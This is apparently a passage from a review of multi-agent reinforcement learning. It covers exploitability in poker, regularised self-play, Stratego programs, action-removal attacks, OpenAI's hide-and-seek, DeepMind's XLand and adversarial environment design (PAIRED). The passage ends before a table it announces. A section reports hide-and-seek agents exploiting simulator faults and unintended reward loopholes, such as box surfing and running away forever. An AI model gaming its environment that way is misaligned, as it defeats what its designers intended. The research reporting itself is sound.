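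Suppose player 1 passes with a queen and player 2 bets. Player 2 was equally likely to receive the jack or the king. It always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability $b$. Calling costs player 1 one chip and wins a pot of three if the bet is a bluff. Compared with folding, a call therefore earns on average

$$\frac{3b-1}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below 1/3, player 1 should fold every queen, and if it is above 1/3, player 1 should call with every queen. At exactly 1/3, folding and calling do equally well. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists the game's equilibria, and in all of them player 2 bluffs with one jack in three after a pass ($b = 1/3$). Player 1 then loses at least 1/18 of a chip a hand on average, however well it plays. The table shows what happens if player 2 changes only how often it bluffs.

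| Player 2 bluffs with the jack | Player 1's best average result, in chips | Player 2's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| never | +1/18 | 1/9 |
| one time in three | −1/18 | 0 |
| always | +1/6 | 2/9 |

### Exact and approximate measurement

A computer can find a best response to a fixed policy by working backwards from the end of the game. At each decision, it weighs the opponent's possible cards by how likely the opponent was to reach that point with them, then picks the action with the best average result. It must make the same choice in all situations the player can't tell apart, which together form one information state.

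Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, average the exploitability of the two seats. If $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is player 1's expected score, this is

$$\frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

The value of the game cancels out, so there is no need to find an equilibrium first. A Kuhn player who plays perfectly in the first seat but never bluffs in the second scores (1/18 + 1/18)/2 = 1/18.

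Researchers have mostly reported exact exploitability only for very small games such as Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate it in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. The games are a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

Stratego is far too large for such methods. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) gives it $10^{535}$ possible states, compared with $10^{164}$ for Texas hold'em. For games of this size, researchers can only find a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, by training an attacker against it.

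That bound can be loose. In one experiment in *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a newly trained attacker won 43% of its Connect Four games against a frozen policy. A copy of the policy would have won about half, leaving draws aside, so the attacker did worse than a copy and was not a best response.

### Why self-play goes round in circles

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected. In Kuhn poker, if player 2 bluffs too often, player 1 learns to call. Player 2 then learns to stop bluffing, player 1 learns to fold, and bluffing works again. Savcı ran plain self-play of this kind on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps. At the end, the two players' combined exploitability was 1.999 out of a maximum of 2.

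As in fictitious play, the average of all the policies in such a cycle can still approach an equilibrium, and several algorithms make use of this. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which dates from 2007, keeps a running total at each information state of how much more each action would have earned than the current policy did. This total, $R(a)$ for action $a$, is the action's regret. In the usual version, the next policy plays each action with probability

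$$\pi(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R(a'),0)}$$

Suppose player 1 calls half the time when it holds a queen, against an opponent who never bluffs. Folding loses one chip and calling loses two, so the policy loses 1.5 chips on average. The regret for folding therefore rises by 0.5 and the regret for calling falls by 0.5, which shifts the next policy towards folding. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) weights each update by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that state. The current policies may keep changing, but their average converges to an equilibrium.

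CFR is the standard method for games small enough to store in a table, but is awkward to combine with neural networks. The simplest neural-network version learns from sampled games and has to reweight them, which makes the learning signal very noisy. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) instead trains one network to approximate a best response and another to imitate the player's average past behaviour.

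Regularisation offers a way to make the latest policy converge, so that no averaging is needed. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method from 2023, chooses each new policy as

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term favours actions that pay. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$, and the third limits how far it can move in one step. If $\rho$ gives every action the same probability, the second term works much like an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random.

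The pull towards the reference stops the policy from cycling. Near an equilibrium, a plain gradient step mostly rotates the policy around it, so the policy's distance from the equilibrium stays the same or grows. If the reference is at the equilibrium and each step also moves the policy 2% of the way towards it, a distance that would have stayed constant shrinks to $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, of its original value after 100 steps.

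However, the reference policy is rarely at the equilibrium. For example, a uniformly random policy sometimes folds a king in Kuhn poker, which is never right. Training with a fixed reference therefore settles slightly away from the equilibrium unless $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

### Seven thousand training runs

PPO also maximises reward, usually includes an entropy bonus and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because of poor settings, especially too small an entropy bonus. They compared PPO, MMD and a third policy-gradient method, PPG, with four specialised methods: NFSP, PSRO, a deep version of CFR called ESCHER, and R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash.

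For each of the seven methods on each of the five games, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds, or 5,250 runs. They then retrained the five best combinations for each pairing of method and game with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 results is partly luck.

The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly on three games and only occasionally succeeded on a fourth, while ESCHER was uncompetitive on all five. Results were similar in matches between the trained policies. The table shows PPO's average score against three of the other methods, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1.

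| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Dark Hex, a blocked move loses the turn | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe, a blocked move loses the turn | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

This is strong evidence against the assumption that PPO cannot work in such games, but weaker evidence that the specialised methods are worse in general. Four of the five games are similar. The researchers tested the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, not any of their dozens of successors. All the methods seemed likely to keep improving after 10 million steps. The policy-gradient methods also started with an entropy setting from earlier work on MMD, while the other methods mostly started with the defaults in public code.

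The results do not support using plain self-play, since all three winning methods were regularised. Both sides of the dispute can agree that self-play without regularisation leads to cycling. They disagree about whether preventing it requires a special algorithm or only a well-chosen entropy bonus.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides some evidence from a larger game, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent trained through policy-gradient self-play and received a reward only for winning. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

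### When a moving reference helps

A reference policy that follows the learner can avoid the bias of a fixed one. R-NaD uses a snapshot of the learner and replaces it every $K$ updates. Savcı's method, GARIP, uses a running average of the learner's past policies. At an equilibrium the learner and its running average are the same, so the pull toward the average vanishes and $\alpha$ doesn't have to shrink.

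Savcı tested both on four board games without hidden information, where plain self-play can also cycle. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker beat each frozen policy, so lower is better.

| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
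| Hex (11 × 11) | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

Moving references helped a lot in Connect Four and Othello. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and beat the GARIP policy in 59% of direct games. The attacker's success against plain self-play fell steadily during training, from 52% to 28%, which suggests that self-play was converging and had no cycle to break. In Hex, no method learned to play robustly.

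Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps in learnable games where plain self-play cycles. The theory supports this, but the evidence that it does not help elsewhere comes from one small game. Savcı also identified cycling in the board games partly from flat exploitability curves, but a learner that is stuck also produces a flat curve, as in Hex.

The reference must not move too slowly either. In the Coin Game, a simple two-player test, a snapshot replaced every 200 updates is on average 100 updates old, about the same as a running average that moves 1% of the way to the learner at each update. With the snapshot, 10 of 40 runs collapsed into easily exploited policies, while none did with the running average. Savcı attributes the difference to the snapshot's maximum age, which is twice its average age. When Savcı made the running average eight times slower, 75% of runs collapsed. The two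 kinds of reference performed about equally well when each used its best settings.

### Stratego, from DeepNash to Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. DeepMind (2022) calls it a game of "bluff and tactics". A player has over $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods behind the best poker programs need more computation as the number of possibilities grows.

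DeepNash used R-NaD without search. Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'* reported that it won 84% of games against top human players. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, that description was too generous, because most players had already left the website where DeepNash played its 50 games, and its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

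Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, with regularised policy-gradient self-play. The reference policy chooses a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. At training iteration $n$, the weight of the pull towards it is

$$\alpha_n=\frac{0.05}{n^{0.3}}$$

so it falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 by the end of training. The size of the updates shrinks as well. When the researchers reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but lost its randomness, which slowed further learning and often made it easy to exploit. Training took 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash's, and cost less than $8,000. The researchers estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost at least $3 million at 2025 prices.

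A second network learned from the self-play games to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos uses it to choose a move as follows.

1. Sample possible sets of hidden pieces, favouring those that fit the opponent's moves so far.
2. Try each legal move against these samples, with the move network playing both sides for the next 39 moves.
3. Average the network's estimates of the final positions to get a value $\hat q(a)$ for each move $a$.
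4. Draw the move at random from the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a)\propto\left[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi(a)^{\beta}\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $\pi$ is the move network's own policy, $\alpha=0.002$ and $\beta=0.02$. The factor $\pi(a)^{\beta}$ keeps the search close to what the network would have played anyway, and the program depends on it heavily.

| Version | Elo rating |
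|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has played at random | 2148 |
| Search without the pull towards the move network | 1733 |

Without that pull, adding search made the program play much worse. The search models the opponent as playing exactly like the move network, so it finds moves that exploit that network's quirks and fail against anyone else. The same over-specialisation occurs in self-play training, but here it occurs within the search for a single move.

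In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly, as AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* points out. He received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. These conditions made the match a better test for exploitable weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous matches. In Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer lost 26–21 with 3 draws to the network without search. Once the researchers added search, he lost 31–14 with 5 draws, even though he had practised against the same opening arrangements.

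Sokota and colleagues report no exploitability figure for Ataraxos and did not train an attacker against the frozen program. Niemeijer's results don't provide a useful lower bound on its exploitability, because he scored 15%, counting draws as half a win, and a copy of Ataraxos would score 50%. He also played only twenty games, far fewer than the trained attackers needed to find KataGo's weaknesses. The code for Ataraxos is public, so other researchers could train an attacker against it.

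### Taking away the victim's moves

Even zero exploitability only rules out exploitation by opponents who play by the same rules. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an attacker that changes the rules by deleting some of the victim's legal actions. For example, a poker player might be unable to fold at a particular moment. A robot with a failed motor or a program that loses access to a service would face a similar problem.

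Kujur alternated between training the victim for 500 games and updating the attacker. The attacker usually removed one action at each decision it targeted. In the largest version of Leduc poker, with 5,531 information states for the victim, a standard learning agent lost 0.09 chips a hand normally, 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. In a medium-sized version, NFSP's loss rose from 0.13 to 1.89. Training victims with randomly missing actions helped little or not at all.

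Not all of these losses reflect poor learning. In Kuhn poker, the attack at full strength forces player 1 to call with a jack, bet with a queen, and pass and then fold with a king. This leaves player 1 with no choices, so a perfect opponent would win 7/6 of a chip per hand from any player 1. Kujur's victims lost about 0.98 of a chip per hand. In Leduc poker, the victim usually keeps some choices, but Kujur did not calculate how well a perfect player would do with them.

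A better test of a finished policy is to remove actions only after training. In Leduc poker, an agent that normally won 0.05 chips a hand lost 0.58 under this test. Agents that continued training under the attack lost 2.65, probably because their opponents were also learning to exploit the missing actions. One could separate poor adaptation from unavoidable loss by fixing the set of missing actions and solving the altered game exactly, which is feasible in a game as small as Leduc.

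### Beating weak players

Low exploitability limits how much a player can lose, but it doesn't ensure that the player wins much from others' mistakes. In Kuhn poker, player 1 can win 1/18 of a chip a hand against an opponent who never bluffs by always betting with a king and never calling with a queen. An equilibrium player 1 still loses 1/18, as it would against a perfect opponent, because it calls just often enough to make bluffing and not bluffing equally good for player 2. Exploiting the mistake is also risky, because the player who folds every queen loses 5/18 a hand if the opponent starts bluffing with every jack.

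Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker agent, AlphaExploitem, to find its opponents' mistakes. Part of its network processes earlier hands against the same opponent. They trained the agent with PPO against a league of its best past versions, a wider set of older versions and deliberately weak players, such as one that nearly always folds and one that nearly always raises.

In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) a hand against weak players from its training and 1.16 against weak players not in its training. Without access to earlier hands, it won 0.54 and 0.52. So about half of its winnings came from adapting to the opponent, and this ability generalised to new opponents. It generalised less well in Kuhn poker, with winnings of 0.38 against familiar players and 0.10 against new ones.

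AlphaExploitem also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player in Leduc poker. Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence that it remained fundamentally sound, but testing against an equilibrium player can miss weaknesses. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player wins no more from a player 2 who never bluffs than from a perfect one, though a best response would win 1/9 of a chip more.

An attacker trained to beat AlphaExploitem would be a stricter test, especially if it could plan across a whole session. It might play badly until the agent adjusts, then exploit the adjustment. Almost all the weak players in the evaluation followed a fixed policy, so they could not try this.

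## Hide-and-seek and generated game worlds, and whether the skills transfer

Poker and Stratego programs face new opponents in the same game, but a policy may also have to cope with a new task. One hope is that competition teaches general skills. OpenAI tested this in 2019 with simulated hide-and-seek, and DeepMind tried a much larger range of games in 2021.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a team game of hide-and-seek built in MuJoCo, the simulator also used for Bansal's wrestlers. One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. The play area has randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first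 40% of each 240-step game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

After that, hiders gain 1 point per step while all of them are hidden and lose 1 point if a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. Agents get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, but those trained by self-play with PPO learned to use both.

| Strategy | Total games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | early in training |
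| Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | about 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp to the shelter and jump in | about 100 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | about 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

Surfing works because agents can move themselves without touching the ground, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on takes the box with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. The hiders' score kept falling after they learned to lock every box, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

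The sequence also depended on the scale of training. Agents took 34 hours to reach the locked-ramp stage, and they never reached it when the batches of data were a quarter of the usual size.

### Loopholes in the simulator

The agents found other faults besides surfing. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper, describes early versions of the game without a boundary. Hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run away forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. Baker and colleagues added a 10-point penalty for straying far outside an 18-metre square. The technology site Packt Hub lists two more exploits. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

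Self-play can find any strategy that the reward and the simulator allow, including ones the designers did not intend. Competition also keeps agents searching for new strategies after the obvious ones stop working. Seekers began surfing about 270 million games after hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. Competing agents are therefore good at finding faults in a simulator, but they can correct an exploit only if the other side has a counter. Hiders could prevent surfing by locking the boxes, but seekers could not counter a hider that never stopped running, so the researchers had to change the reward.

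Agents can find unintended strategies without exploiting a fault in the physics. In a variant of the game, seekers collected food and hiders lost points for every piece taken. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders protected it within the rules by pushing the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and walling them in with boxes.

### Five transfer tests

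To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, Baker and colleagues gave them five single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They compared three starting points: a network trained on hide-and-seek, a network with random weights, and a network trained by curiosity. The curious agent received a reward of

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times it had visited state $s$, so unfamiliar states paid more. In four of the tasks, all three networks then trained on the new task. In the counting task, the researchers froze each network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory.

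| Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Watch six boxes move behind walls, then say how many went each way | slightly worse than curiosity |
| Find and lock a box, then return to the starting point | slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | slightly better than both |
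| Build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as random weights, but slower to learn |

The last result is striking because hiders build shelters in nearly every game. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents could move objects precisely during hide-and-seek but could not apply that skill elsewhere after a little further training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network's skills were too entangled with the original game. They think the agents succeeded on three tasks by reusing what the network had learned about recognising objects and places, whereas the other two tasks required them to reuse whole skills.

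Repeating the tests with networks saved at each of the six stages supports part of this explanation. The network from the last stage did 20% better than the one from the first at locking a box and returning. Later networks had no clear advantage in the two building tasks, even though the first network was saved before the agents had learned to use any tools. The counting ability was strongest at the first stage and then disappeared. So the later rounds of competition may have improved memory and navigation, but they did not produce a general skill at building.

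The agents coped better with small changes to hide-and-seek itself. When the researchers raised the number of hiders from three to as many as six, or the number of ramps from two to four, the hiders' score fell only gradually. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the seekers also faced an unfamiliar game, and the score can stay steady while both sides play worse, as in Paint Wars. Training a new seeker against frozen hiders would be a stricter test.

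### XLand's generated games

AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents had to learn each game separately. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind wanted an agent that could play games it had never encountered. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), they trained agents on about 700,000 games in XLand, a simulated 3D environment with up to three players.

A program generates each world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps, then placing objects and players. Worlds of 9 × 9 tiles alone allow more than $10^{16}$ layouts. Another program writes the games by combining simple conditions, such as "I am holding the black cube" or "the purple sphere is near the yellow pyramid". A goal can offer several options, each with one or more conditions. The reward in state $s$ is

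$$r(s)=\max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 otherwise. A player therefore earns a point for every step in which all the conditions of at least one option hold. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". Some games are competitive, some are cooperative and many are a mixture. The agent receives a description of its own goal as an input, but not the other players' goals or its own reward.

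Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. Before training on a task, the agent and a player that acts at random each try it ten times. If $R$ is the agent's score and $R_0$ is the random player's, the task has to pass three tests:

1. $\Pr[R>a]<p$, so the agent does not already score highly too often.
2. $\Pr[R>R_0+b]>q$, so the agent beats random play often enough to be able to learn.
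3. $\mathbb{E}[R_0]<c$, so random play is not enough.

The thresholds $a$, $b$, $c$, $p$ and $q$ also change during training. The researchers trained several agents at once and periodically replaced a weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one and its thresholds. They repeated this process for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of other players.

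### What the XLand agent could and could not do

The main test had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven sets of other players. The researchers rejected any training world or game that matched one in the test, including games that differed only in the colours of the objects. They also kept 42 hand-written tasks out of training.

The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of the generated test tasks. According to Stooke and colleagues, the rest were impossible even for people, for example because they required an opponent to pick something up. One point out of a possible 900 is an easy standard to meet, but the agent averaged 585 on the hand-written tasks. It could play hide-and-seek without having trained on it, moving away from the seeker as the hider and following its opponent closely as the seeker. In capture the flag, it usually took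 the opponent's cube and found its way home, which the previous generation's agent had often failed to do.

The agent had not trained on hide-and-seek, but it had trained on games where its goal was to see another player who had some goal other than hiding. Only the combination of goals was new. Stooke and colleagues also played 13 saved versions of the agent against one another and found that later versions were better at both hiding and seeking. The agent had never trained against these versions, but they all came from the same training run, so they are a limited sample of possible opponents.

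The agent scored nothing on six of the hand-written tasks. Three required it to lead or herd another player to a particular place. Two required it to use objects as tools to climb or to cross a wide gap. In the sixth, it could see a cube but could not reach it directly. In the gap task, the agent fell into the chasm and could not get out. The training worlds varied enormously, but none contained a place from which a player could not escape, so the shortcut of treating every drop as safe had always worked.

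On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent initially scored 39% of the maximum. After 30 more minutes of training on each task, it scored 77%, compared with 9% for new agents given the same 30 minutes. In one of the tasks where it had scored nothing, it learned to lead another player to a target floor.

This result looks much better than the transfer from hide-and-seek, but the tests differ. XLand's hand-written tasks describe goals in the same language as its training games, so the trained agent could already interpret them. An agent trained from scratch had to learn the language, the controls and the task in half an hour. Stooke and colleagues did not train an agent without other players, so their results do not show how much competition contributed.

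### Recent tests of transfer

The closest recent follow-up is *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025), which trained drones to race each other in simulation, with a reward for winning. It compared these drones with others trained alone and rewarded for progress along the track. Both methods used the same simulator, random variations and hardware. The competitive policies worked more reliably on real drones and generalised to some extent to new opponents. Their advantage was especially clear when the course had obstacles. This is good evidence that competitive training can help a policy transfer from simulation to reality. However, the comparison changes both the reward and the presence of an opponent, so it can't separate their effects, and it covers only racing.

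MAESTRO, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), chooses opponents and environments together, favouring pairs with high regret (a large gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own). Its tests include laser tag levels and Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not trained on, though the games themselves were familiar.

*AgentGarten* (2026) studies transfer in the opposite direction, from pretraining to hide-and-seek, using a pretrained agent that can reason about its earlier games and revise its strategy. In a version with one hider and one seeker, the agents quickly learned to use tools in ways similar to the 2019 strategies. Prior knowledge can therefore replace much of the trial and error, but this does not show that hide-and-seek teaches skills useful elsewhere.

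### Difficulty, variety and amount of training

The experiments only partly separate the effect of harder environments on agents' robustness from the effects of variety and training time. Environments that get harder often also get more varied, and agents usually train longer in them.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek with and without random walls | variety, and the strategies available | batch size | six stages with walls, two to four without |
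| Early and late hide-and-seek networks | opponents' skill and amount of training | the game | better memory and navigation, no clear gain in building |
| XLand with and without the task filter | difficulty and mix of tasks | 20 billion training steps | 65% lower score on the agent's weaker tasks without the filter |
| XLand's fifth generation and a longer-running fourth | teacher and pool of other players | training time | fifth generation better |
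| Drones trained in competition and alone | opponent and reward | simulator, random variations and hardware | more reliable transfer to real drones with competition |

The hide-and-seek results show that different kinds of variety have different effects. When Baker and colleagues fixed the team sizes and the number and shapes of the boxes but kept the random walls, agents still went through all six stages. Without walls, they reached four at most. Walls add variety but also give hiders something to build against, so they may have helped only by making shelters easier to discover. Baker and colleagues counted stages in this comparison and did not test whether the agents generalised better.

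XLand's filter provides the best evidence about difficulty, because the agents had the same number of training steps with and without it. The filter rejects tasks that are too easy or too hard, so the result supports choosing tasks near the limit of what an agent can do rather than making them as hard as possible. Self-play benefits from evenly matched opponents for much the same reason.

A large number of tasks also doesn't guarantee useful variety, as the chasm showed. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to measure whether opponents pose different challenges, which is to run a tournament and look for opponents against whom the other side's players rank in different orders. Across Pong and two pursuit games, choosing opponents by tournament results gave stronger and more diverse strategies than choosing them by their behaviour.

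Researchers could separate the effects of the number of worlds, the quality of opponents and the length of training by first training four groups of agents for the same number of steps, one for each combination of few or many worlds and weak or well-matched opponents. They could then train some agents in each group for longer and test all the agents on tasks with features missing from every training world, such as a chasm with no way out.

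## Adversaries that design the training environment

XLand used a filter to reject training tasks that were too easy or too hard. Researchers have also trained adversaries to choose the tasks. Rather than playing against the learner, such an adversary sets the conditions the learner faces, such as the forces on a robot's body or the walls of a maze. Its reward depends on how well the learner does, and the form of that reward matters because an adversary rewarded simply for the learner's failure can make the task impossible.

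### Pushing a robot off balance

A policy trained in simulation may fail on a real robot because the floor is more slippery or the body is heavier than in the simulation. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat such differences as extra forces. High friction, for example, acts like a force on the feet against the direction of motion. They reason that a policy that can withstand an adversary's pushes should also withstand errors in the simulator.

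Let $\mu$ be the robot's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's. At each step, the robot takes action $a^1_t$ and the adversary applies force $a^2_t$. The robot receives reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$, so training looks for

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

The researchers trained the robot and the adversary in turn, freezing one while the other learned, so that the robot would not over-specialise against one fixed adversary.

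They tested the method on five simple simulated bodies, including a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary could push only at chosen points, such as the feet. One of its subtler tactics was to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole, and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

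Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each body, with and without an adversary, then changed the mass of the body or the friction of the ground. When the friction changed, the policies trained without an adversary lost much of their reward, while those trained with one lost less. The same was true for most combinations of mass and friction. Adversarial training also didn't lower the best scores much when there was no disturbance. The best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best ordinary one, and the best scores for the pole, the hopper and a swimming robot were almost equal.

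The researchers also froze the finished policies and trained new adversaries against them. The adversarially trained policies again did better, though the new adversaries were similar to the ones used in training. The ordinary policies had trained without disturbances, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned adversary is better than random pushes or randomly varied masses.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) describes a harder test, in which each frozen policy faces the worst adversary found in ten training runs. Policies trained against a single adversary coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but policies trained against a group of adversaries did better against the learned attackers. The method worked only when it updated just the most damaging adversaries in the group.

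### Why a purely hostile designer fails

Pinto and colleagues had to limit the adversary's strength, because a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from succeeding. The right limit is hard to find. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also converge faster than the robot, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper's method measures how badly the robot performs relative to the size of the disturbance, so the adversary can't do better just by making the disturbance larger.

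Without a suitable limit, an adversary can overpower the policy it is training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a hopper against an adversary that could twist its joints. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the hopper's to equal the hopper's. After that, the adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero and kept it there.

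An adversary that designs mazes has the even simpler option of walling off the goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes and let an adversary keep the mazes where the mouse scored lowest. In most runs, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ones. The mouse then did badly even in easy mazes, probably because it almost never received a reward to learn from.

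### Minimax regret

Regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's own, offers a way round this problem. For an environment $\theta$ and a policy $\pi$ with expected score $U^\theta(\pi)$,

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}U^{\theta}(\pi')-U^{\theta}(\pi)$$

In an impossible environment, no policy can score higher than the learner, so the regret is zero and the designer gains nothing by proposing it. A minimax-regret policy minimises the largest regret over all environments. Dennis and colleagues use an example with two policies and two environments to show how this differs from maximising the worst score.

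| Policy | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximising the worst score selects policy A, which scores 100 points lower than policy B in the first environment and one point higher in the second. Minimax regret selects policy B.

Random generation, also called domain randomisation, has a different weakness. It trains for a good average, so it can favour a policy that fails in some environments. In another example from the paper, one policy scores 75 in each of five environments, while five other policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. The first policy has the lower average, 75 against 80, but it never fails if 75 counts as success. Its worst regret is 25 and theirs is 100, so minimax regret selects it.

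### PAIRED and its three agents

A designer cannot calculate regret directly, because the best achievable score is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate regret using a reference agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three agents: the learner, the reference agent and the designer, which they call the protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary.

1. The designer builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then the walls, one block at a time.
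2. The learner and the reference agent each attempt the maze several times.
3. The reference agent's best score minus the learner's average score gives the estimated regret.
4. The designer and the reference agent train to raise this number, and the learner trains to lower it.

The table compares the designer's reward in PAIRED with that of a purely hostile designer, whose reward is minus the learner's score.

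| Maze | Reference agent's score | Learner's score | Hostile designer's reward | PAIRED designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Only the reference agent does well | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The hostile designer earns the most reward by walling off the goal, while the PAIRED designer earns the most with the third maze, which the learner could still learn to solve.

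Faster solutions also earn higher scores, so if the learner fails in two mazes that the reference agent can solve, the shorter maze usually produces more regret. The designer therefore tends to start with the easiest mazes that the learner can't yet solve, and has to find harder ones as the learner improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested transfer on human-designed mazes that were absent from training. The learner could see only a small area in front of it. The table shows how often it reached the goal in the two hardest mazes, over ten attempts by each of five trained agents.

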